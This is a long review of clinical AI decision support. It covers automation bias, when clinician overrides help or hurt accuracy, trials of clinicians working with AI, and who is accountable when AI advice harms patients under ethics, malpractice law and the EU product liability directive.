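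After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Those who answered before seeing the system's recommendation had become less confident in their first answers by the third set of recordings, although those answers were as good as before. Trust in the system did not clearly fall until the fourth set. Being told that the system was 96% accurate may have led participants to blame themselves when they disagreed with it.

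A real system would rarely fail this completely within an hour, and doctors normally have more information about a patient than a heart sound. These differences do not clearly make errors easier for doctors to catch in practice, because a fault that appears over several months, or only in some patients, would probably be harder to notice.

### Rejecting good advice

Following the system looks dangerous in these experiments mainly because the researchers made the system wrong so often. With an accurate system, clinicians may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice.

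In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind it, or neither. Three months later they saw the same photographs again, this time with an AI system's answers, which were right for 95 of the 100.

In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinicians' original answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were then right 95.9% of the time. In the other 104 they rejected the AI's answer and were right only 31.7% of the time. Professors rejected it more often than the trainees did, in 34% of disagreements, but even they were right in just 11 of their 26 rejections. Junior residents were right in 8 of 48.

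The figure of 31.7% is low, but it should not be compared with the AI's overall accuracy of 95%, because clinicians did not reject its answers at random. The AI was wrong about 5 photographs, which makes 65 wrong answers across the 13 readers. The published counts imply that it was right in 55 to 71 of the 104 rejected cases, or 53% to 68%. Clinicians had therefore picked out cases where the AI was unusually likely to be wrong, but accepting its answer every time would still have given 22 to 38 more correct diagnoses.

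The study probably makes the AI look better than it is. The researchers used only photographs on which two experts had agreed, which excluded the hardest ones, and all the photographs came from the hospital where they had trained the system. Everyone worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from three months' more experience or from remembering the photographs. In 33 readings, clinicians abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it, so some changes of mind had nothing to do with the AI. The typical reading took three seconds, and a doctor with the patient in front of her might be better at judging when to disagree with the AI.

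### How a right to override can lower accuracy

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A clinician reviews every answer. She overrides 60 of the 100 wrong answers, which is good going, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. The number of correct answers is then

900 + 60 − 90 = 870.

She has caught most of the system's errors, but accuracy has still fallen from 90% to 87%. The system is right so often that rejecting a small share of its right answers does more harm than catching most of its wrong ones does good. The table keeps her habits the same (she overrides 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones) and changes only the system.

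| System's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 180 | 70 | 81.0% |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

Her review helps as long as the system is less than about 86% accurate. Above that it does harm, and the harm grows as the system improves. In general, if *e* is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers she overrides and *f* the share of right answers she overrides, her review raises accuracy only when

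*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a system is 95% accurate, a clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one in order to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

For yes-or-no questions, her overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the first example, only 60 of 150 are. It does not matter whether she is generally better than the system. If she overrode 20 of its 1,000 answers and was right about 15 of them, accuracy would rise from 90% to 91%, even if she would have done much worse than the system on the other 980.

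To choose those 20, she needs information the system lacks, such as that an oxygen sensor has slipped off or that an old operation has changed how the scan looks. A different opinion alone is a much weaker reason to override it. She also needs to know for which patients the system tends to fail. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) proposes a second program that warns her when a patient differs greatly from those in the system's training data. Finally, she needs the hospital to follow up the patients for whom she overrode the system and tell her how they fared, because otherwise she cannot tell whether she is right about 15 in 20 or 8 in 20.

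The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are in medicine. A radiologist who overrides the software to take a closer look at a head scan it has cleared may save a life, and loses only a few minutes if the software was right. Suppose missing a bleed is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary second look. She should then override whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above about 5%, even though most of her overrides will be wrong and will lower the accuracy figure. Overriding the software to cancel a scan or send a patient home requires much more confidence.

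### Clinician alone, system alone and both together

Hospitals often assume that a clinician and a system together will do better than either alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose testing whether the pair does better than the system and at least as well as the unaided clinician. In their study, participants scored 81% with advice that was 90% accurate, so they did worse than the system alone. When the AI was bad, they did worse than without it.

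Two other studies compared all three. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 trial described earlier, measured diagnostic reasoning scores, and the ear study measured the share of correct diagnoses.

| Study | Clinicians alone | System alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, doctors | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Yi and colleagues, professors | 78.7% | 95% | 89.7% |
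| Yi and colleagues, senior residents | 65.0% | 95% | 93.8% |
| Yi and colleagues, junior residents | 54.4% | 95% | 86.6% |

In every row, clinicians using the system did better than clinicians alone and worse than the system alone, although the two-point gain in the trial by Goh and colleagues was small enough to be chance. With help, the senior residents overtook the professors, who had been much better on their own. The residents switched to the AI's answer in 84% of disagreements, compared with 66% for the professors, and deferring more often helps when the system is better than its users.

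This does not mean that a hospital would do better without clinicians. Someone had to write the cases for Goh and colleagues and choose which facts to include, and in the eardrum study someone had to point the camera. Much of the difficulty in a real consultation is working out what to ask. The assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested could not have produced a diagnosis alone, because its only input was the questions the doctors chose to ask and the patients' answers.

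The family doctors in that trial included the right diagnosis among up to three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference 2.7 to 22.6 points). They also put it first more often, in 57% compared with 47.8%, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The gain may be smaller in practice, since the cases were deliberately difficult and the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

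The strongest evidence that clinicians and software can work well together comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the reading work by 44%. It did not seem to miss more cancers, as 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

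Readers may well overlook some cancers that the software does not mark, as the eye-tracking study suggests, but MASAI suggests that over a whole screening programme the software can help them find more cancers than they overlook in this way. Software may not help as much with other tasks. Sánchez suggests that AI support works best when it points to something the clinician can quickly check, such as a marked area on a scan. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one, so a doctor cannot easily tell when to accept it. This would explain why Goh and colleagues found so little benefit, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

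### Tests of the proposed remedies

Explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice in the experiments described earlier, so researchers have tried other remedies.

One popular safeguard is to make clinicians form their own view before they see the system's, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. A doctor who has already committed to an answer should be less likely to adopt the machine's without thinking, and Mishra recommends something close to this. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by having half of their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, then letting them change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

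Cognitive forcing, in which people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, did not help. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. They gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed. The difference between the groups does not establish that cognitive forcing is harmful, since each group had only 24 people and the mismatched pictures in those recordings may have confused them in different ways. Cognitive forcing may also help with richer cases, where a doctor can collect evidence for her view. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could preserve diagnostic skill as well, though it takes some time. But a hospital has no good reason at present to rely on it to catch errors.

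Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to buy, but its effect is mostly unknown. All 44 physicians in the trial of wrong ChatGPT advice had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. As Sánchez points out, the course did not make them immune, but it may still have helped, and the trial could not test this because it had no untrained physicians to compare them with. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people with AI training. To find out whether a course works, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not and then give both groups the same wrong advice.

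Longer clinical training seems to offer some protection, though a hospital cannot provide it in 20 hours. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, the level of radiology training appeared to protect residents strongly against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller. Dratsch and colleagues found a smaller benefit from experience, and the professors in the ear study sometimes switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

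Showing clinicians how uncertain an output is has produced the most promising result so far. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an estimated accuracy with a red, amber or green light. The estimate was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

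Unlike cognitive forcing, the lights showed physicians where to look closely, which they need to know to override well. But the physicians who benefited saw both the test result and the lights, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one, in which case the light will be green. A doctor who has learned to relax at a green light would then be worse off than one with no light. Before installing such lights, a hospital should test them on its own patients and the system's real errors to find out how often they are green when the system is wrong.

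## Who is accountable for a recommendation

If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from a decision support system and her patient dies, the family will want someone to answer for it. A company developed the system, a hospital bought it and chose its settings, and the doctor acted on its advice. Each can say, often truthfully, that someone else controlled an important part of the decision.

### Moral responsibility, professional accountability and liability

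A person is morally responsible for a harm if they deserve blame for it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, justify it and accept the consequences. Doctors and nurses have this duty as professionals, to their patients, their employers and the bodies that license them. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm, and it can exist without moral blame.

Blame, the duty to compensate and the duty to explain often occur separately. A nurse who ignores a sepsis alert because she is watching a film deserves blame and could lose her job, even if the patient is well and there is no harm to compensate. A company that sells a faulty heart monitor may have to pay an injured patient even if its engineers were careful. A head of surgery may owe a family an explanation for an operation that she neither performed nor knew about.

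In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, in which hospitals and companies do not always decide who must validate, monitor and correct a system, or make sure that those people do it. Agyei does not mean that no law applies. A hospital can have a legal department, a complaints procedure and an insurer, but nobody responsible for switching off a failing model.

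### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if two conditions are met, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) applies both to clinical AI. The control condition requires that the person controlled the action, or lost control through recklessness. The knowledge condition requires that they understood the action and its likely consequences well enough, or failed to understand them through negligence. For example, a doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with an undiscovered allergy is not to blame unless she failed to ask about allergies.

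Habli and colleagues use the example of the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis. Doctors treat dangerously low blood pressure in these patients with fluids and with vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels, but they still disagree about the right balance. The system analyses 48 features of the patient's record and recommends a dose range of each treatment for every four-hour period. Its developers trained it on past cases to avoid deaths, without giving it a target blood pressure. When Habli and colleagues wrote, researchers had only compared its advice with past treatment, and no doctor had followed it.

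A doctor using such a system would have less control than one working alone. She could refuse its advice but not change how the system produced it, and its developers could not build in every factor a doctor would want included. The electronic record does not capture all of a patient's fluid gains and losses, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much. It also makes each recommendation without using the patient's earlier states, so it could suggest a sudden change in vasopressor dose that most doctors would avoid.

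She would also know less. She could not see how the system had turned 48 features into a dose, and she would have no firm standard to compare the dose with, because best practice in sepsis is unsettled and keeps changing.

Habli and colleagues accept that the doctor meets both conditions for her final choice to follow or refuse the advice. But they argue that this choice is only part of the decision, because the system has already interpreted the data. Telling her to make the final decision leaves her with a dilemma. If she works out the treatment herself, the system adds little, and if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and knowledge than before.

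A doctor faces this dilemma only when an error has no sign that she could notice in the time available. In the example, she could catch the error by checking whether the patient is swollen with fluid, without calculating the ideal dose from scratch. Effective oversight has the same limit, and a hospital can find out in advance which of a system's errors doctors would be unable to notice in time.

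Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability, and that any assessment of it should include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians. The exceptions for recklessness and negligence deserve more attention than their paper gives them. If a hospital installs a system without testing it on its own patients, not knowing how often it will fail there is no excuse, because the hospital could have found out. When no clinician seems responsible for a recommendation, the responsibility may often belong to people who made careless decisions months earlier.

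### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions, usually the manufacturer or the user.
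3. When a machine learns, its behaviour depends on what it has learned, and neither its manufacturer nor its user can control or predict it well enough.
4. So when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Matthias as writing that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. He also thinks holding someone responsible anyway would offend our sense of justice. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

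The third premise combines two problems that *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) separates: a machine that acts autonomously weakens people's control, and one that is opaque and learns on its own is hard to predict. Most clinical decision support systems only advise, so the first problem is smaller in a hospital than on a battlefield, where philosophers have also applied the argument. The second is just as serious in a hospital, because a doctor cannot predict an opaque model's output for her next patient.

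But a hospital that makes surgeons work for 30 hours without sleep is responsible when one of them injures a patient, even though nobody could predict which patient, because it could predict that some would be hurt. Similarly, a hospital that has tested a sepsis model knows roughly what share of cases the model will miss. If people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the individual harm, the third premise is true of single outputs but often false of the decision to use the system.

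Some philosophers go further and deny that there is a real gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls them deflationists and contrasts them with fatalists such as Matthias, who think that nothing can close the gap. Deflationists argue that moral institutions are flexible and can deal with new technology as they have dealt with other uncertain risks. Daniel Tigard, the best-known defender of the view that there is no gap, has developed a forward-looking idea of responsibility, in which people respond to a harm by correcting what caused it. A hospital could do this by retraining a model or withdrawing it. That would protect the next patient, but a family who thinks that somebody wronged their father may feel that it doesn't address the wrong.

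Another reply is that people can take on responsibility for something they did not do. Goetze, a philosopher discussed in *The Accountability Horizon*, calls this vicarious responsibility and bases it on a person's moral entanglement with whatever caused the harm. Parents do something similar when they apologise and pay for a window their child has broken. A medical director could likewise accept responsibility for a system's errors before the hospital switches it on. She would be a sensible choice because she can insist on seeing its error rate first and can refuse to deploy it.

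But accepting responsibility in advance does not make a person guilty. If the director examined good evidence and made a reasonable decision, she has done nothing wrong when the system fails, whatever she signed. Her promise gives the family someone who must explain, apologise and put things right. The risk is that a hospital could ask the most junior person on the ward to sign instead.

The last reply is that someone can answer for a decision without having controlled it. Government ministers answer to parliament for the mistakes of officials they have never met. Similarly, a doctor can explain why she followed a recommendation, what she checked and what she knew of the system's record, even though she had no control over how the system produced the recommendation. *The Start Button Problem* points out that neither this approach nor the rival one of keeping machines under human control has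 won general agreement.

A patient may sometimes die without anyone deserving blame, even though the system was well tested and the hospital and doctor were careful. Medicine already has such deaths, for instance from drug reactions that no one could have predicted. The family is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, whether or not anyone is at fault. Hospitals should worry more about calling a death a responsibility gap when negligence was behind it, because then nobody looks for the negligence.

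### Nissenbaum's four barriers and Watson for Oncology

This negligence can be difficult to find. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, bugs, the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer system, whose reliability differed between New York and Copenhagen, is a useful test case for accountability. Agyei lists it among the documented examples of unclear responsibilities for clinical AI. Suppose a patient in Copenhagen had received a worse treatment because her oncologist followed the system's advice.

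The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a result, it may be impossible to identify one person who caused it. IBM's engineers wrote the software, cancer specialists in New York helped to train it, managers in Copenhagen chose to try it, and the oncologist followed its recommendation. The New York specialists may have given excellent advice for their own patients. The managers may have relied on IBM's claims, and the oncologist may have relied on the managers.

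Nissenbaum worried that people come to see bugs as an unavoidable part of software and so stop asking who should have prevented them. The problem is harder with Watson, because the program may contain no programming error and still give a bad recommendation. A recommendation that suits a New York hospital can be wrong in a country with different patients, drugs and guidelines. Even then, someone decided to sell or use the system in a place where it had not been shown to work.

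People can make the computer a scapegoat to avoid answering for their own decisions. An oncologist might tell a patient that the computer recommended the treatment, as if that made the oncologist no longer responsible for it. In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, some respondents worried that clinicians and the government would blame AI for their own mistakes.

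Ownership without liability means a company keeps the rights to its software and the income from it, but disclaims responsibility in the licence for what the software does. The hospital then bears a risk it cannot inspect. This barrier is the easiest of the four for lawmakers to remove, because they can make the owner liable.

A patient in surgery depends on dozens of people, so hospitals put one senior doctor in charge of the case, and the family knows whom to ask. Hospitals could likewise make the clinician ultimately responsible for whatever a decision support system recommends, but this may be unfair to the clinician.

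### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, although the operator had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and absorb the force so that the people inside are protected. In Elish's use, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

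A clinician with final responsibility is not always in this position. Suppose a doctor follows the AI Clinician's advice and gives more fluid to a patient whose legs and lungs are plainly full of it. She had the information, time and authority to refuse, so it is fair to blame her. Now suppose a surgeon relies on a software-generated summary that omits a patient's reaction to an anaesthetic. He had ten minutes with the patient, and the full record would have taken two hours to read, so he could not realistically have found the error. Blaming him would protect whoever bought the software and gave him so little time.

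A nurse who dismisses her fortieth sepsis alert of the shift may deserve some of the blame if that patient has sepsis, because she could have examined the patient. But someone else chose the cut-off that produced 40 alerts and decided how many nurses would answer them. If an investigation ends with her, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for those decisions as well as her own, and the hospital will probably keep the same cut-off.

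There is still a good argument for final responsibility. If nobody in particular must answer for a decision, each person may assume that another has checked it. Patients also want someone to be responsible. One participant quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interviews and other qualitative studies, said that the doctor always has the responsibility to check, and that the AI is "just a tool". But holding a clinician responsible helps only where being more careful would help, and it does not give the surgeon in the example another two hours.

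A hospital can fairly hold clinicians responsible for errors they have a realistic chance of catching. For other errors, it should name as accountable someone who controls the system's purchase, settings or staffing.

### Whom people blame

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), Nouis, Uren and Jariwala interviewed 40 staff at one National Health Service trust in the West Midlands of England, including clinicians, administrators and AI developers. Twenty-eight said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 said developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. One doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame "falls on the developers" if the AI's advice is wrong.

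A developer in the same study was unsure whether the user or the algorithm is at fault when a system puts a patient too low in the queue. The trust did not connect the systems' logs to its procedure for investigating serious incidents, so its investigators might not have been able to tell which was at fault. The study's participants all worked at one trust, so their views cannot be generalised to the whole health service, and people with strong views may have been more willing to take part. The paper also gives two different breakdowns of its participants. In the more detailed one, only eight of the 28 clinicians were doctors or nurses and most of the others worked in laboratories, so the study is weak evidence of what bedside staff think.

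Junior doctors in Australia gave similar answers. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% said the clinician alone would be responsible for an adverse event involving AI. Others chose the clinician with the hospital (24%), the clinician with the developer (21%), or all three (3%), so 86% gave the clinician at least a share. The other 14% named the hospital and the developer, and nobody named the developer alone. These doctors had less say in buying such systems than almost anyone in the hospital, so their answers look like acceptance of a crumple zone, where blame falls on people with little control. But they may also have been thinking of errors a clinician could catch.

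In four of the studies reviewed in *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the share of respondents who worried about accountability for an AI misdiagnosis ranged from 12% to 85%. The pooled figure of 38% has a confidence interval from 9% to 73%, so we can infer little from it about endoscopists in general.

Members of the public seem more willing to blame the hospital when AI is involved. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments that Choi, Kim and colleagues published in 2026. The first compared reactions to injuries caused by medical care that involved an AI, a human doctor, or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a doctor was, and were more likely to say they would take legal action.

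The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Either the AI did the main task with limited supervision, the doctor reviewed the AI's output, or the doctor actively combined the AI's advice with an independent assessment. Participants who read about the third arrangement held the hospital significantly less responsible and were less likely to say they would complain.

This counts against a simple version of the crumple zone, in which people overlook the institution and blame whoever is nearest. But the experiments measured what people said they would do, and an injured patient with a lawyer may act differently. Choi and colleagues suggest that a hospital may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, which is reasonable if the collaboration is real. But the second result could also tempt a hospital to describe its doctors as closely involved while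 giving them a minute per output. That could reduce complaints without making anyone safer. If the blame then moved from the hospital to those doctors, the hospital's publicity would have created a crumple zone.

*The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh, which found that laypeople spread responsibility across the people and machines involved. The Sydney and West Midlands answers fit this finding fairly well. Most people do not seem to think that one party must bear all the responsibility, although courts may need to decide who pays.

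### Malpractice law and the pressure to defer

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this failure caused the injury. There are about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year, with payouts totalling $4 billion, according to the Cambridge account.

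An article in Becker's Hospital Review, an American trade publication, describes claims other than malpractice that patients can bring under existing law. They can sue a developer for product liability over a defective design, poor warnings or undisclosed updates. They can sue a hospital for corporate negligence if it deployed a system unsafely, trained its staff badly or failed to monitor the system. In practice, according to the article, liability can fall inconsistently on clinicians, developers and hospitals because the United States has no coordinated approach.

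Malpractice law could also change how doctors treat a system's advice. The law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines diagnose better than doctors, the standard of care will come to require using them. A doctor who overrides the machine and is wrong will then be hard to defend, so doctors and their insurers will prefer to follow its advice. Over time, fewer doctors will practise diagnosis, leaving fewer people able to notice the machine's mistakes or produce new human judgements for it to learn from. To prevent this, they wanted the law to require meaningful human participation.

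This pressure could harm patients. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about 100 patients, and the doctor is right about 60 of them and the system about the other 40. If she always overrides the system, 40 patients get the wrong treatment, compared with 60 if she always follows it. If courts hold her liable for every wrong override but for only a quarter of the cases in which she followed wrong advice, she would be liable in 40 cases if she always overrode the system and in 15 if she always followed it. Deferring would reduce her legal risk, but 20 more patients would get the wrong treatment.

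If the system were right about 60 of the 100, the same pressure would push her towards the better choice. Deference is therefore harmful only where the doctor has good reason to disagree. Courts and hospitals could protect overrides in those cases by judging the doctor's decision on what she knew at the time.

While a system is new, most competent doctors do not use it, and a doctor who departs from normal practice on its advice may struggle to defend herself. The law therefore encourages her to ignore good advice when it is unusual. The problem Froomkin and colleagues predict becomes serious later, once using the system is itself normal practice. By then, a hospital may already have lost some of the skills it would need to work without it.

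### The European Union's new product liability rules

Under product liability, an injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps this principle from the 1985 law it replaces and clearly extends it to software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will not help patients harmed by older systems that have not changed.

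A patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This would be very hard with an opaque model, so the directive eases the burden of proof in two ways, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient faces "excessive difficulties" of proof because the product is technically complex. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

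Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale, either through an update or as the system continues to learn, as long as the system remains under the manufacturer's control. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification or update made after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them.

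Under these provisions, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. This could be awkward for hospitals, some of which now train sepsis models on their own patients' data. If the supplier designed and supervises this training, it probably stays in control. A hospital that altered a model on its own initiative might become the manufacturer, and a court would have to decide how much alteration is substantial.

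The rules still leave many injured patients without a claim, because an error alone does not make a product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a company states that its model misses 40% of sepsis cases at a given cut-off, the family of a patient it missed cannot prove a defect from that miss alone. They would have a stronger case if the model performed much worse than the company had stated. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence.

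National parliaments must turn the directive into law before patients can normally rely on it against a company, and many are late. Early in November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The firm did not count Germany as finished, although Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The German parliament's summary, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), describes the reform as the first comprehensive one since 1989.

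The German act lets courts order third parties, as well as the company being sued, to disclose evidence. A hospital that holds the log of a system's recommendations could presumably receive such an order. If the company refuses to disclose its evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective, but it makes no such presumption when a third party refuses. A patient could therefore still lose because a hospital had failed to keep its records. Finland and Sweden have made claims somewhat easier by dropping the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof.

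In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI. Its consultation runs until January 2027, and the government will decide whether to legislate only after a final report expected late that year. Northern Ireland must adopt the European rules in the meantime, so patients there may have different rights over the same software from patients in the rest of the UK.

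The directive governs manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does not settle what the doctor owes. Clinicians who use a system carelessly are still subject to negligence law. But the directive makes it easier for a patient to seek compensation from a company with money and insurance, which should reduce the temptation to sue the doctor simply because her name is on the record.

### Sharing responsibility in advance

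Most reform proposals would divide responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. The table applies the fairly detailed division in the Becker's Hospital Review article to the case of the patient who received too much fluid.

| | Duties under the proposal | When the death would be this party's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sound design and data, honest performance claims, disclosure of limits and updates | It knew that the system could miss fluid overload and did not tell the hospital |
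| Hospital | Careful buying, testing on local patients, secure systems, staff training | It knew about the problem and did not warn its doctors, or left them no time to examine patients |
| Clinician | Appropriate use, checks in proportion to the risk, a record of why she followed or overrode the advice | She knew about the problem, had time to examine the patient and gave the fluid anyway |

Under this division, each party answers largely for what it could find out and change. Each also has a reason to pass on what it knows, since a developer that warns the hospital, for example, has done part of its duty. Habli and colleagues recommend that developers produce a safety case, a document setting out why a system is acceptably safe and what they have assumed. An investigator could use it to see who had accepted which risk.

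The proposal comes from an opinion article, and nobody has tested whether it would lead to better care or fairer verdicts. It also requires a clinician to make every final decision about diagnosis and treatment. Unless the hospital limits the number of decisions and allows time for each, that rule would recreate the crumple zone that shared responsibility is supposed to prevent.

Sharing responsibility can also bring back the problem of many hands, if all three parties accept it in general and then argue about every case. Contracts can reduce this by stating who must test each update, who must tell staff about it and who pays if they don't. Such contracts matter more where the law sets no liability standards for AI errors, as in most of Europe. The Becker's article cites a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office, in which only four countries reported having such standards.

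Sometimes a patient will die even though all three did their duty, because the system made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Before it starts using a system, a hospital could agree to investigate such deaths, explain them to the family and pay compensation without requiring proof of fault. The hospital would pay for some harms it could not have prevented, but it chose to use the system and benefits from it, whereas the patient usually had no say in that choice.

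## Which decisions belong to the clinician and which to the machine

Responsibility for a death is easier to divide if the hospital decided beforehand who had the right to make which decisions. Decision authority is the right to decide a patient's treatment rather than advise on it. Software can advise, as when a sepsis model flags a patient and a nurse works out what to do. It can prepare an action for approval, such as an antibiotic order that a doctor releases with one click. It can also act on its own, sending the order to the pharmacy before anyone has looked at it.

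The difference between software that advises, software that prepares orders and software that acts is clearest when a doctor is tired or busy. If the software only advises and she does nothing, the patient's treatment stays the same. If it has prepared an order, the easiest thing to do is click to approve it. If it acts, the patient gets the drug unless someone steps in. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore distinguishes between drafting a set of orders and placing them, and recommends human review before serious or irreversible actions rather than at the end as a formality.

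### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) presents the most detailed recent scale. Real systems fit its five levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows or organises information | A 3D picture of a patient's lungs, built from scans |
| A1, advisory decision support | Warns or recommends | Epic's sepsis model |
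| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | Utah's prescription renewals in their first phase |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval of each case | Autonomous diabetic-eye screening |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | None in full |

Two boundaries matter most. At the action-enablement boundary, between A1 and A2, the software starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. At the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, it starts to carry them out without a person authorising the individual case. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the start of delegated execution as the critical transition.

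The lung software at A0 leaves the choice of operation to the surgeon. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe a test in which ten surgeons planned operations for 140 cases with and without the software. With it, they identified unusual anatomy 8% more accurately and planned 25% faster.

At A3, the best-known system is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor interprets the photographs first. In the 900-patient trial that supported the authorisation, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.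 The implantable defibrillator is a much older example at this level, because it delivers a shock without anyone approving it first.

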